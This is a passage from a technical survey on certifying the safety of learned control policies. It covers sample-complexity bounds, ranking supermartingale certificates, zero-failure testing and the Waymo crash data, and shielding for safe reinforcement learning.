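Papers differ on how strong an assumption it is to know $p_{\min}$. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) use $p_{\min}$ to certify a learned policy and call the assumption "mild and standard". They argue that it restricts only the transitions that exist. Palasamudram and colleagues, also including Bansal, present an algorithm that makes increasingly fine guesses of $p_{\min}$. They write that $p_{\min}$, the mixing time and the expected distance are "typically unknown".

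The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of systems in mind. Ashok and colleagues call knowing $p_{\min}$ a relatively light assumption. Their examples are chemical reactions, whose rates scientists usually know within limits, and models written in the language of the PRISM model checker, where a user can find the smallest probability in the text. Kueffner and colleagues repeat these examples but add that when probabilities depend on uncertain quantities such as error rates, an engineer may know every possible transition and still have no lower limit on how likely each one is. Machine failures are usually of this kind, so the sceptics have the better argument for safety work.

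There are at least three places to look for a bound, and each has its own weakness.

Physical knowledge is most useful when there are few possible outcomes and none is very rare. In a simulated example by Fu and Topcu, a robot on various terrains reaches the intended cell with probability 0.75 to 0.95 and otherwise ends up in a neighbouring one. If the misses divide evenly between two neighbours, $p_{\min}$ is 0.025. But the bound has to cover every transition, including those the engineer did not anticipate, such as a wheel coming off.

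When a continuous system is divided into cells, the transition probabilities depend on how it is divided. If a gust moves an aircraft by a normally distributed amount, the probability of moving into a cell one standard deviation wide, centered six standard deviations from the mean, is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Halving the intervals in all twelve of the aircraft's variables splits each cell into 4,096 and further reduces typical transition probabilities by a similar factor.

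A simulator's code can supply a lower bound on its nonzero transition probabilities that is certain to hold for the simulator. If each step uses one random number with 53 binary digits, every transition probability is a multiple of $2^{-53}$, or about $10^{-16}$. But seeing a transition that rare with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 2,000 years at a million steps a second. A more useful bound requires someone to read the code and find the smallest probability in it. Someone who can do that may also be able to extract the transition graph, which is more helpful. Neither bound covers rare events that the simulator omits.

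### When the bound is wrong

A $p_{\min}$ below the true minimum keeps the guarantee valid but requires more samples. The guarantee no longer holds if $p_{\min}$ is too high, because the learner may mistake the waiting state in the four-state example for a dead end, as the algorithm that guesses $p_{\min}$ did in its early stages. If an engineer sets $p_{\min}$ to 0.01 but the exit has a probability of 0.0001, the learner has a 93 per cent chance of missing the exit in 690 tries, not the 0.1 per cent the engineer expected. If it misses the exit, it reports with high confidence that no policy succeeds more than half the time.

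For safety, the same mistake produces false assurance. Suppose flying straight and level has a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step. The learner would almost certainly see no failure in 690 tries and would conclude that the aircraft could fly this way forever. But at ten steps a second, about 30 per cent of ten-hour flights would end in failure.

Samples can refute a proposed $p_{\min}$ but never confirm it. If a transition occurs three times in 10,000 tries, its probability is clearly below 0.01. If it never occurs, the data fit a probability of zero and a probability of $10^{-12}$ equally well.

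An engineer can show how the conclusion depends on $p_{\min}$ by working backwards from the number of tries. If $n$ tries produce no exit, the data support the conclusion that none exists, provided $p_{\min}$ is above roughly $\ln(1/\delta')/n$. With a million tries and $\delta' = 0.001$, that threshold is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. The report on the policy can then state that its claim holds only if no hidden exit has a probability between zero and $7 \times 10^{-6}$. An assessor can judge that condition more easily than a value of $p_{\min}$ chosen at the start.

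### Hazards of one in a billion

An environment with a hazard of $10^{-9}$ per step has a $p_{\min}$ of at most $10^{-9}$. The learner needs 6.9 billion samples of each relevant state-action pair, which would take 22 years for a single pair at ten samples a second. The aviation limit is stricter because it applies per flight hour. At ten decisions a second, $10^{-9}$ per hour is about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per step, and sampling one pair would take eight years even in a simulator that runs a million steps a second. Knowing $p_{\min}$ lets the learner calculate how many samples it needs to detect a rare event, but does not reduce that number.

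Choosing a larger $p_{\min}$ assumes most of what the safety argument was supposed to establish. A value of $10^{-6}$ per step means that every hazard is either absent or occurs at least once every 28 hours or so of operation, on average. To justify that value, an engineer would have to rule out every hazard that is possible but rarer.

Expected conditional distance avoids this difficulty only for tasks with a loose tolerance. On the 50-step route, a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ can ignore the one-in-a-billion crash, which changes the value by only $5 \times 10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the cut-off formula gives 10 billion steps for a task that takes 50. For pure safety, the target is the failure the learner tries to avoid, so the definition of Asadi and colleagues measures how long failure takes under the policy that delays it most. If some policy has a constant hazard of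 $10^{-9}$ per step, this time is at least a billion steps.

With a time limit, an engineer can instead divide the hazards into those the learned model covers and those it leaves out. Suppose the events left out have a total probability of at most $\beta$ per step. Over $H$ steps they add at most $H\beta$ to the probability of failure, by the same reasoning as for errors in a simulator. For a warehouse robot that makes deliveries of 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 0.01, the model can leave out events with a total probability of $10^{-6}$ per step. These add at most 0.001 to the probability of failure, and the learner can use a much larger $p_{\min}$ for everything else. For a ten-hour flight, the allowance for such events is only the $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per step calculated above, and the evidence that they are that rare has to come from engineering analysis.

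## Checking a policy that has already been learned

An approval process can test the finished policy instead of relying on a guarantee from the learner. Testing is easier than learning because it doesn't require comparing the policy with every alternative. Whether tests can replace the missing guarantee depends on whether the requirement has a time limit.

### Success within a fixed mission

Suppose the policy must reach its goal, or avoid failure, within $H$ steps. Each test run then either succeeds or fails, and the runs are independent if the machine starts afresh each time. Let $q$ be the true probability of success and $\hat q$ the fraction of successes in $n$ runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives

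$$\Pr(|\hat q - q| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 18,400 runs.

The formula does not include the number of states or any transition probability, so it applies equally to a small grid and to an aircraft controlled by a neural network. Rare events do not undermine the result, because an event too rare to appear in the test runs is also too rare to change the success probability much. The result is an absolute figure, so an engineer can compare it directly with a safety limit without knowing how good the best policy is.

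Longer missions do not require more runs, but each run takes longer. One machine would need 21 years for 18,400 ten-hour missions. The runs must also not have been used in training or selection. If a developer tests 100 candidate policies and submits the best, the estimate has to hold for all 100 at once, which takes about 41,500 runs of each.

### Success with no end date

Suppose a policy has run for a million steps without a failure, and the requirement is that it never fails. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$ per step, the chance of such a record is $(1-h)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which drops below 5 per cent once $h$ exceeds about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the hazard is no higher than that. At that hazard, the policy gets through the next 100 steps with probability 0.9997 and through the next million with probability 0.05. The record is consistent with a hazard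 of zero, but also with a small positive hazard, which would eventually lead to failure if it stayed constant. More testing without a failure would lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays constant. A controller whose step counter overflows at step two million would pass the test and then fail. Splitting the same million steps into 10,000 separate missions of 100 steps avoids this assumption. If none fails, we can be 95 per cent confident that each mission succeeds with probability at least 0.9997, however the hazard varies within it. This conclusion covers only missions of that length.

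One observed failure refutes the claim that a policy is permanently safe, but no finite number of successful runs can confirm it. Falsification methods search for a run that violates the specification. Manganaris and colleagues describe these methods as effective at finding bugs but class them among those with weaker guarantees than verification, because a search that finds no violation proves little.

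Reaching a goal is easier to check, because a run that reaches the goal has succeeded whatever happens afterwards. If 3,000 runs out of 3,000 reach the goal, the policy reaches it with probability at least 0.999, at 95 per cent confidence. This kind of test cannot show that the probability is exactly 1.

### Ranking supermartingales

Akshay and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether samples can establish a probability of exactly 1 by way of a certificate, a mathematical object whose stated conditions prove the claim. Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale. It assigns every state $s$ a rank $V(s) \ge 0$, which works like a distance to the target. From every state outside the target set $T$, the expected rank after one step must be lower by at least some fixed amount $\kappa > 0$:

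$$V(s) \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\,V(s') + \kappa \qquad \text{for every } s \notin T.$$

The rank may rise on an unlucky step, as long as it falls on average.

The main example has three states. In its simplest form, the start state always leads to a waiting state, which leads to the target with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise back to itself. The expected number of steps to the target works as a rank. It is 0 at the target, $1/p$ at the waiting state and $1 + 1/p$ at the start. From the waiting state, the expected next rank is $(1-p)/p = 1/p - 1$, which is 1 less than the current rank.

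To see why such ranks prove that a run reaches the target, let $s_k$ be the state after $k$ steps and add $\kappa$ to the rank for every step taken:

$$Y_k = V(s_k) + \kappa k,$$

with $Y$ frozen once the run arrives. The rank falls by at least $\kappa$ on average while the other term grows by $\kappa$, so $Y$ never rises on average. A random quantity with this property is a supermartingale. If it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. On a run that never arrives, $Y_k$ is at least $\kappa k$ and so passes every level. The probability of such a run is therefore at most $V(s_0)/\lambda$ for every $\lambda$, which makes it zero.

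Conversely, if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state of a finite environment, a certificate exists, because the expected number of steps to the target is finite and serves as the rank. A single crashed state from which the target cannot be reached rules out a certificate, even if the policy never enters that state.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

In the three-state example, a careful learner will not certify the policy until it has seen a step into the target. By the same calculation as for the waiting state in the earlier pair of environments, to succeed with probability $1-\delta$ it needs

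$$N \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 10^{-4}$, this is about 30,000 samples. Since $p$ is unknown, Akshay and colleagues conclude that nobody can say in advance how many samples are enough to learn a certificate.

The claim in their proof that a correct certificate requires seeing the step into the target is slightly too strong. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the definition for every $p$ above zero, so a learner could output them without taking any samples. But it would output the same ranks if the waiting state had no exit, and then they would be wrong.

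The theorem can still be proved with a different pair of environments. Take two states, $a$ and $b$, each of which stays put with probability $1-p$. In one environment, $a$ exits to $b$ and $b$ exits to the target, so a certificate must satisfy $V(a) > V(b)$. In the other, $b$ exits to $a$ and $a$ exits to the target, so it must satisfy $V(b) > V(a)$. No set of ranks satisfies both conditions, and the learner cannot tell the environments apart until it sees an exit. The rest of the argument is the same as for learning a policy.

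Checking a certificate that someone else supplies is no easier. In the three-state example, 2, 1 and 0 are valid ranks exactly when $p$ is above zero. A verifier that has seen no exit must give the same answer whether $p$ is zero or tiny but positive. Accepting the ranks is wrong in the first case, and rejecting them is wrong in the second.

As with learning a policy, the theorem rules out only a number of samples fixed in advance, so a tester who keeps sampling may still succeed. Once the tester has observed a chain of transitions from every state to the target, the tester can conclude that the policy reaches the target with probability 1. This conclusion has no statistical error, because an observed transition must exist. However, the tester needs a complete list of the states, and a machine that can crash never meets the condition, because no chain leads from the crashed state to the target.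 To show that such a machine reaches the target without crashing, the tester would have to prove that certain transitions do not exist.

### Certificates when the minimum probability is known

Akshay and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that $p_{\min}$ is known, as some of the learning algorithms in the previous section do. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate all the transition probabilities from samples. Let $\eta$ be the sum of the absolute errors.
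2. In the estimated model, calculate the expected number of steps to the target from each state, and use these numbers as ranks.
3. Check that the estimates are accurate enough. In the estimated model, the expected rank drops by exactly 1 per step. In the true environment it drops by at least $1 - B\eta$, where $B$ is the highest rank, so the ranks remain valid if $\eta < 1/B$.

The role of $p_{\min}$ is to limit $B$ beforehand. If every state has some route to the target of at most $D$ steps, the expected time to arrive is at most $D/p_{\min}^D$. After an allowance for errors in the model, the required accuracy is

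$$\eta < \frac{(p_{\min}/2)^D}{D}.$$

With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $D = 10$, this is about $10^{-14}$, and estimating a probability to that precision by counting takes roughly $10^{28}$ samples. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on $D$ is necessary.

Most of that sampling is needed to get the ranks right. Checking only whether the policy reaches the target with probability 1 requires observing one transition toward the target from each state. With 100 states, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 and the ability to sample from any state, about 760 samples per state, or 76,000 in all, are enough to find a route to the target from every state with 95 per cent confidence, provided such routes exist.

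Knowing $p_{\min}$ does not make every proposed certificate checkable either. Suppose a state with rank 1 leads either to the target, with rank 0, or to a detour with rank 2 that always ends at the target. The ranks are a certificate exactly when the expected next rank is below 1, which happens when the target is more likely than the detour by any margin. No finite sample can distinguish an arbitrarily small margin from a tie, even when $p_{\min}$ is 0.4.

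The experiments used seven small environments. For each one, Akshay and colleagues calculated ranks in one model, changed its transition probabilities slightly to get a "true" environment, and checked whether the ranks were still valid there.

| Environment | Total error $\eta$ | Highest rank $B$ | Guaranteed drop $1-B\eta$ | Smallest actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
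| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Acyclic graph | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.96 |

The certificate was valid in all seven environments, although the theory guaranteed this in only four. In the 100-state environment, a single rare transition raised the highest rank so much that the guarantee no longer held, although the transition hardly affected the drop anywhere.

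This is only mild evidence that the condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the experiment involved no sampling and the alterations were not the most damaging ones of their size. For example, a state next to the target in the first cycle has rank 150. Moving 0.0083 of its transition probability from reaching the target to staying put would use the same total error but raise its expected next rank by about 1.25. That is more than the drop of 1, so the certificate would be invalid.

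### The zero-failure rule

Safety targets mostly concern rare failures over a finite amount of operation, and for these there is a cheaper test than the one with 18,400 runs. Suppose the true probability of failure per trial is $r$ or more. Then $n$ trials all succeed with probability at most $(1-r)^n$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-r)} \ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r}.$$

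Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is below $r$ takes about $3/r$ trials without a failure. For example, a limit of one failure in a hundred missions requires 299 missions without a failure. A trial can also be an hour or a mile, if the failure rate is roughly constant over time or distance.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines at 3,000 hours a year |
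|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 10 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These are minimum figures. One failure during the test raises the required number of trials from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$, and two failures raise it to $6.3/r$. A policy also needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails at half the limit completes $3/r$ trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for one that fails at a tenth of the limit.

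### The case against testing to one in a billion

Engineers had this argument about conventional software long before it arose for learned policies. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, so observing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

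They then looked at two possible shortcuts. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

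The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it could complete the test in 16 days. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli saw no way to speed up its tests enough. A learned policy that makes ten decisions a second has the same problem when it is tested on real hardware.

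Computers have since become much faster. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own argument from the early 1990s and accepted that fast simulation had relaxed the statistical limit. They added that the doubt then concerns other things, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether the program that judges each outcome does so correctly. If an assessor thinks there is even a one per cent chance that the simulator is seriously flawed, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence in the real machine much above 99 per cent.

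Littlewood and Strigini's original paper examined several kinds of argument, including testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each reached a limit as the requirement became stricter, and even together they fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Readers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand. They deny having proposed one and say that what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

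Some practitioners have responded to this work by rejecting probabilities for design faults altogether. Others argue that because nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, regulators are right to approve software on the quality of its development. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which development practices make accidents rare enough is itself a question about probabilities. They seem right, and their point is stronger for learned policies, where there is less experience to link any training practice to a failure rate. Strigini (2025) restated the practical benefit of setting out the probabilistic argument, which is that it may show that a claim is outlandish, but also that a more modest claim would hold with some further evidence.

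### What driverless mileage shows

Road vehicles have far looser safety targets than aircraft, and test mileage has begun to approach what those targets require. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

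That project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, and they add millions more each week. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
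| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced 58. Even with so few crashes, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human figure. The reduction in injuries has also been steady. An analysis of the first 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The benefit varies by type of crash. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

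The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most and raises the injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgement. Waymo had 64 of these crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix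 and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because the law does not require them to publish their mileage, and it considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

So there is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver does on the same kinds of street. Several stronger claims do not follow:

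- **Deaths.** Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles also applies only if nobody dies.
- **Careful drivers.** The benchmark is the average driver, not a careful one. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them from these data.
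- **Other conditions.** The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow.
- **Passengers.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. This probably explains only part of the difference, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by the same 82 per cent.
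- **The policy alone.** The record belongs to the whole service, including the staff who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations.

At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. A record of that length without a failure would support an upper limit of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per hour. Supporting the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ would take about 280 times as much driving without a failure.

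### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores anything known about a policy before the test. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such knowledge could substantially reduce the mileage required if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one.

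*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor needs to state only partial knowledge, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

A simple case shows how much this can save. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $r_0$, and wants to show that it is at most $r$. The worst prior puts the favourable probability exactly at $r_0$ and the rest just above $r$. After $n$ hours without failure, confidence in the claim is at least

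$$\frac{\theta e^{-r_0 n}}{\theta e^{-r_0 n} + (1-\theta)e^{-rn}}.$$

With $r = 10^{-9}$, $r_0 = 10^{-10}$ and $\theta = 0.9$, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 830 million hours, compared with three billion under the zero-failure rule. With $\theta = 0.5$ it takes 3.3 billion hours, so the prior knowledge saves no time. It saves much time only if the assessor is nearly convinced already, and for a learned policy it is hard to say what evidence could justify 90 per cent confidence in a rate of $10^{-10}$.

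The method also confirms the limit on claims without an end date. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident that the policy can never fail, and has no view about the failure rate if it can. The worst-case prior puts the other 50 per cent on a failure rate too small for the test to detect. The conservative confidence that the policy will never fail therefore stays at 50 per cent, however long the policy runs without failure.

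These calculations depend on the quality of the records used. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a driving command through or intervenes, and that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They show that if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an attempt to use the data cautiously can give dangerously optimistic results. Classifying the failures is also difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether the alarm was false.

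### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most test miles are uneventful, so a tester can save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If $P$ is the probability of a run in real operation and $Q$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat q = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(\text{run } i)}{Q(\text{run } i)}.$$

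A failure in a situation that the test makes a thousand times more common therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a car's policy can fail only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and such encounters happen on one trip in a million. To show that the policy fails on at most one trip in a billion, a tester has to show that it fails in at most one encounter in a thousand. That takes 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure, instead of three billion ordinary trips.

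Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs, but the tester has to know how often each dangerous situation arises and that the simulator reproduces it faithfully. The 3,000 runs do not supply this knowledge. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester thought, the true failure rate may be ten times the limit. The result also does not cover failures in situations that the tester never thought to simulate.

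### When the evidence expires

Every calculation so far assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same, but the policy changes at each update, or continuously if it keeps learning in service. Retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour in any situation, including those the developer did not mean to change, so strictly the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. If a developer updates the policy every three months, 1,000 machines that each run 3,000 hours a year collect 750,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, those hours cannot support an upper limit on the failure rate below $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour.

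Waymo's figures pool all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about how the company develops and approves software than about the version now on the road. Waymo does not base approval on these figures, and evaluates each new release separately before deployment.

Changed conditions raise the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors tend either to reuse all the earlier evidence or to discard it. They propose giving it partial weight through conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a degree of confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old. In their example, a car that has driven through the winter continues into the summer, when adverse situations fall from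 14 to 9 per cent of the total. Even though conditions have improved and the software is unchanged, 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse lets 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

Conditions can also get harder. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. The published crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they could not have shown whether the cars were safe there.

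## Guarantees from models, shields and run-time monitors

An engineer can also place a shield between an unverified learned policy and the machine. The shield checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The guarantee comes from the model and the shield, so it holds for any policy, but someone has to justify the model. A developer who retrains the policy can keep the same proof, although test results from the old policy no longer apply.

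### Computing where failure can still be avoided

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Nobody knows how the heating cost depends on the water level, so the policy has to learn it.

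A shield that only stopped the policy from opening the valve on a full tank would act too late, because a valve opened just before that point can't close again for three seconds. The shield therefore has to work out in advance which states are already lost. It does so by treating the problem as a game in which the controller picks the actions and an opponent picks any outcome the model allows. Start with $W_0$, the set of all states that do not themselves violate the specification. Then repeatedly remove every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside the current set:

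$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_i \,\}.$$

In a finite model this stops after at most $|S|$ rounds, because each round except the last removes at least one state. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in $W$.

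For the tank, any level above 99 litres counts as a violation. The first round removes every level above 97 at which the valve must stay open for one more second, since 2 litres may flow in and none out. The second round removes levels above 95 at which it must stay open for two more seconds. Opening the valve above 93 litres could lead to one of these states, so the shield forbids it. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

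The shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can replace unsafe choices after the learner makes them. Replacement also works with a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. But the shield has to stay on after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended.

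### Why the probabilities do not matter

The calculation depends only on whether each outcome is possible. The shield blocks an action that could cause a crash, whether the probability of the crash is one in a trillion or one half. The same shield therefore works for all transition probabilities that share a transition graph, so there is no need to estimate them. Within its model, the shield ensures that $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ holds with probability exactly 1, which no number of samples can guarantee.

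The graph supplies the prior knowledge that is missing in the impossibility theorem. In the theorem's pair of environments, the graph shows which action leads to the bad state. Without it, a cautious model would have to include the possibility that either action leads there. The waiting state would then be outside the winning region, and the shield would have no action to allow.

An honest model of a real machine has the same difficulty. Brakes can fail, so if the model includes total brake failure, a car approaching an obstacle is never in the winning region. Engineers leave such events out of the model and limit their probability separately. Let $\rho$ be the probability that something happens during a mission that the model excludes. The shield prevents violations until then, so

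$$\Pr(\text{failure during the mission}) \le \rho.$$

The mission's safety limit then applies to $\rho$, and the shield provides no evidence that $\rho$ meets it. If the model instead includes impossible transitions, the shield is stricter than necessary, but the proof still holds.

### When some risk is acceptable

If every action carries some risk, a shield has to allow actions whose risk is small enough, so it must take probabilities into account. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that rules that block an action when it is much riskier than the safest alternative guarantee no particular level of safety, because small risks add up. If a rule allows an extra failure probability of 0.001 at every step, a policy's failure probability can reach 63 per cent in a thousand steps.

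They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the probability of failure and still allow every policy that meets it. Suppose a machine goes left or right with equal probability. On either side it can take a safe action or a risky one that always fails, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action on just one side meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. When the machine has gone left and the policy proposes the risky action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that meets the limit, but allowing it on both sides would let through a policy that always fails.

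A shield can meet the limit by allowing the risky action only on the left, for example. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, adding a newly observed choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. They extend the shield between runs, because extending it during a run is unsafe. In the example, extending it during a run would allow the risky action on whichever side the run went. Every run would then fail, although each extended shield is safe by itself.

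Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by making the policy declare in advance where it will take its risks. The policy starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted failure probability. Before each step, it assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, which must be at least the shield's upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from there. The average must not exceed the current budget $y$:

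$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \le y.$$

With a budget of 0.5, the policy can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. Any policy that stays within its budgets meets the limit. Under some technical conditions, the rule loses almost no reward compared with the best safe policy.

When the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each one from samples and apply the rule to the worst values in the intervals. Like the learning methods discussed earlier, this requires either the transition graph or $p_{\min}$. They tested it on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval-based shields met it, though on one task small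 samples gave intervals too wide to build any shield. Each test used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the failure probability is below about 6 per cent, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start from a known graph and improve the shield while the policy learns. Their shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and it can be useless if that number is too small. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1 per cent of the final policy's runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. No runs were unsafe with a lookahead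 of 100 steps or more.

In the aircraft environment, 8.3 per cent of the final policy's runs were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5 per cent. Often no action met the limit, so the shield allowed the actions closest to the safest known option. A strict shield would also block the exploration needed to improve the shield, so the learner bypassed it to take a random action on 5 per cent of steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an aircraft.

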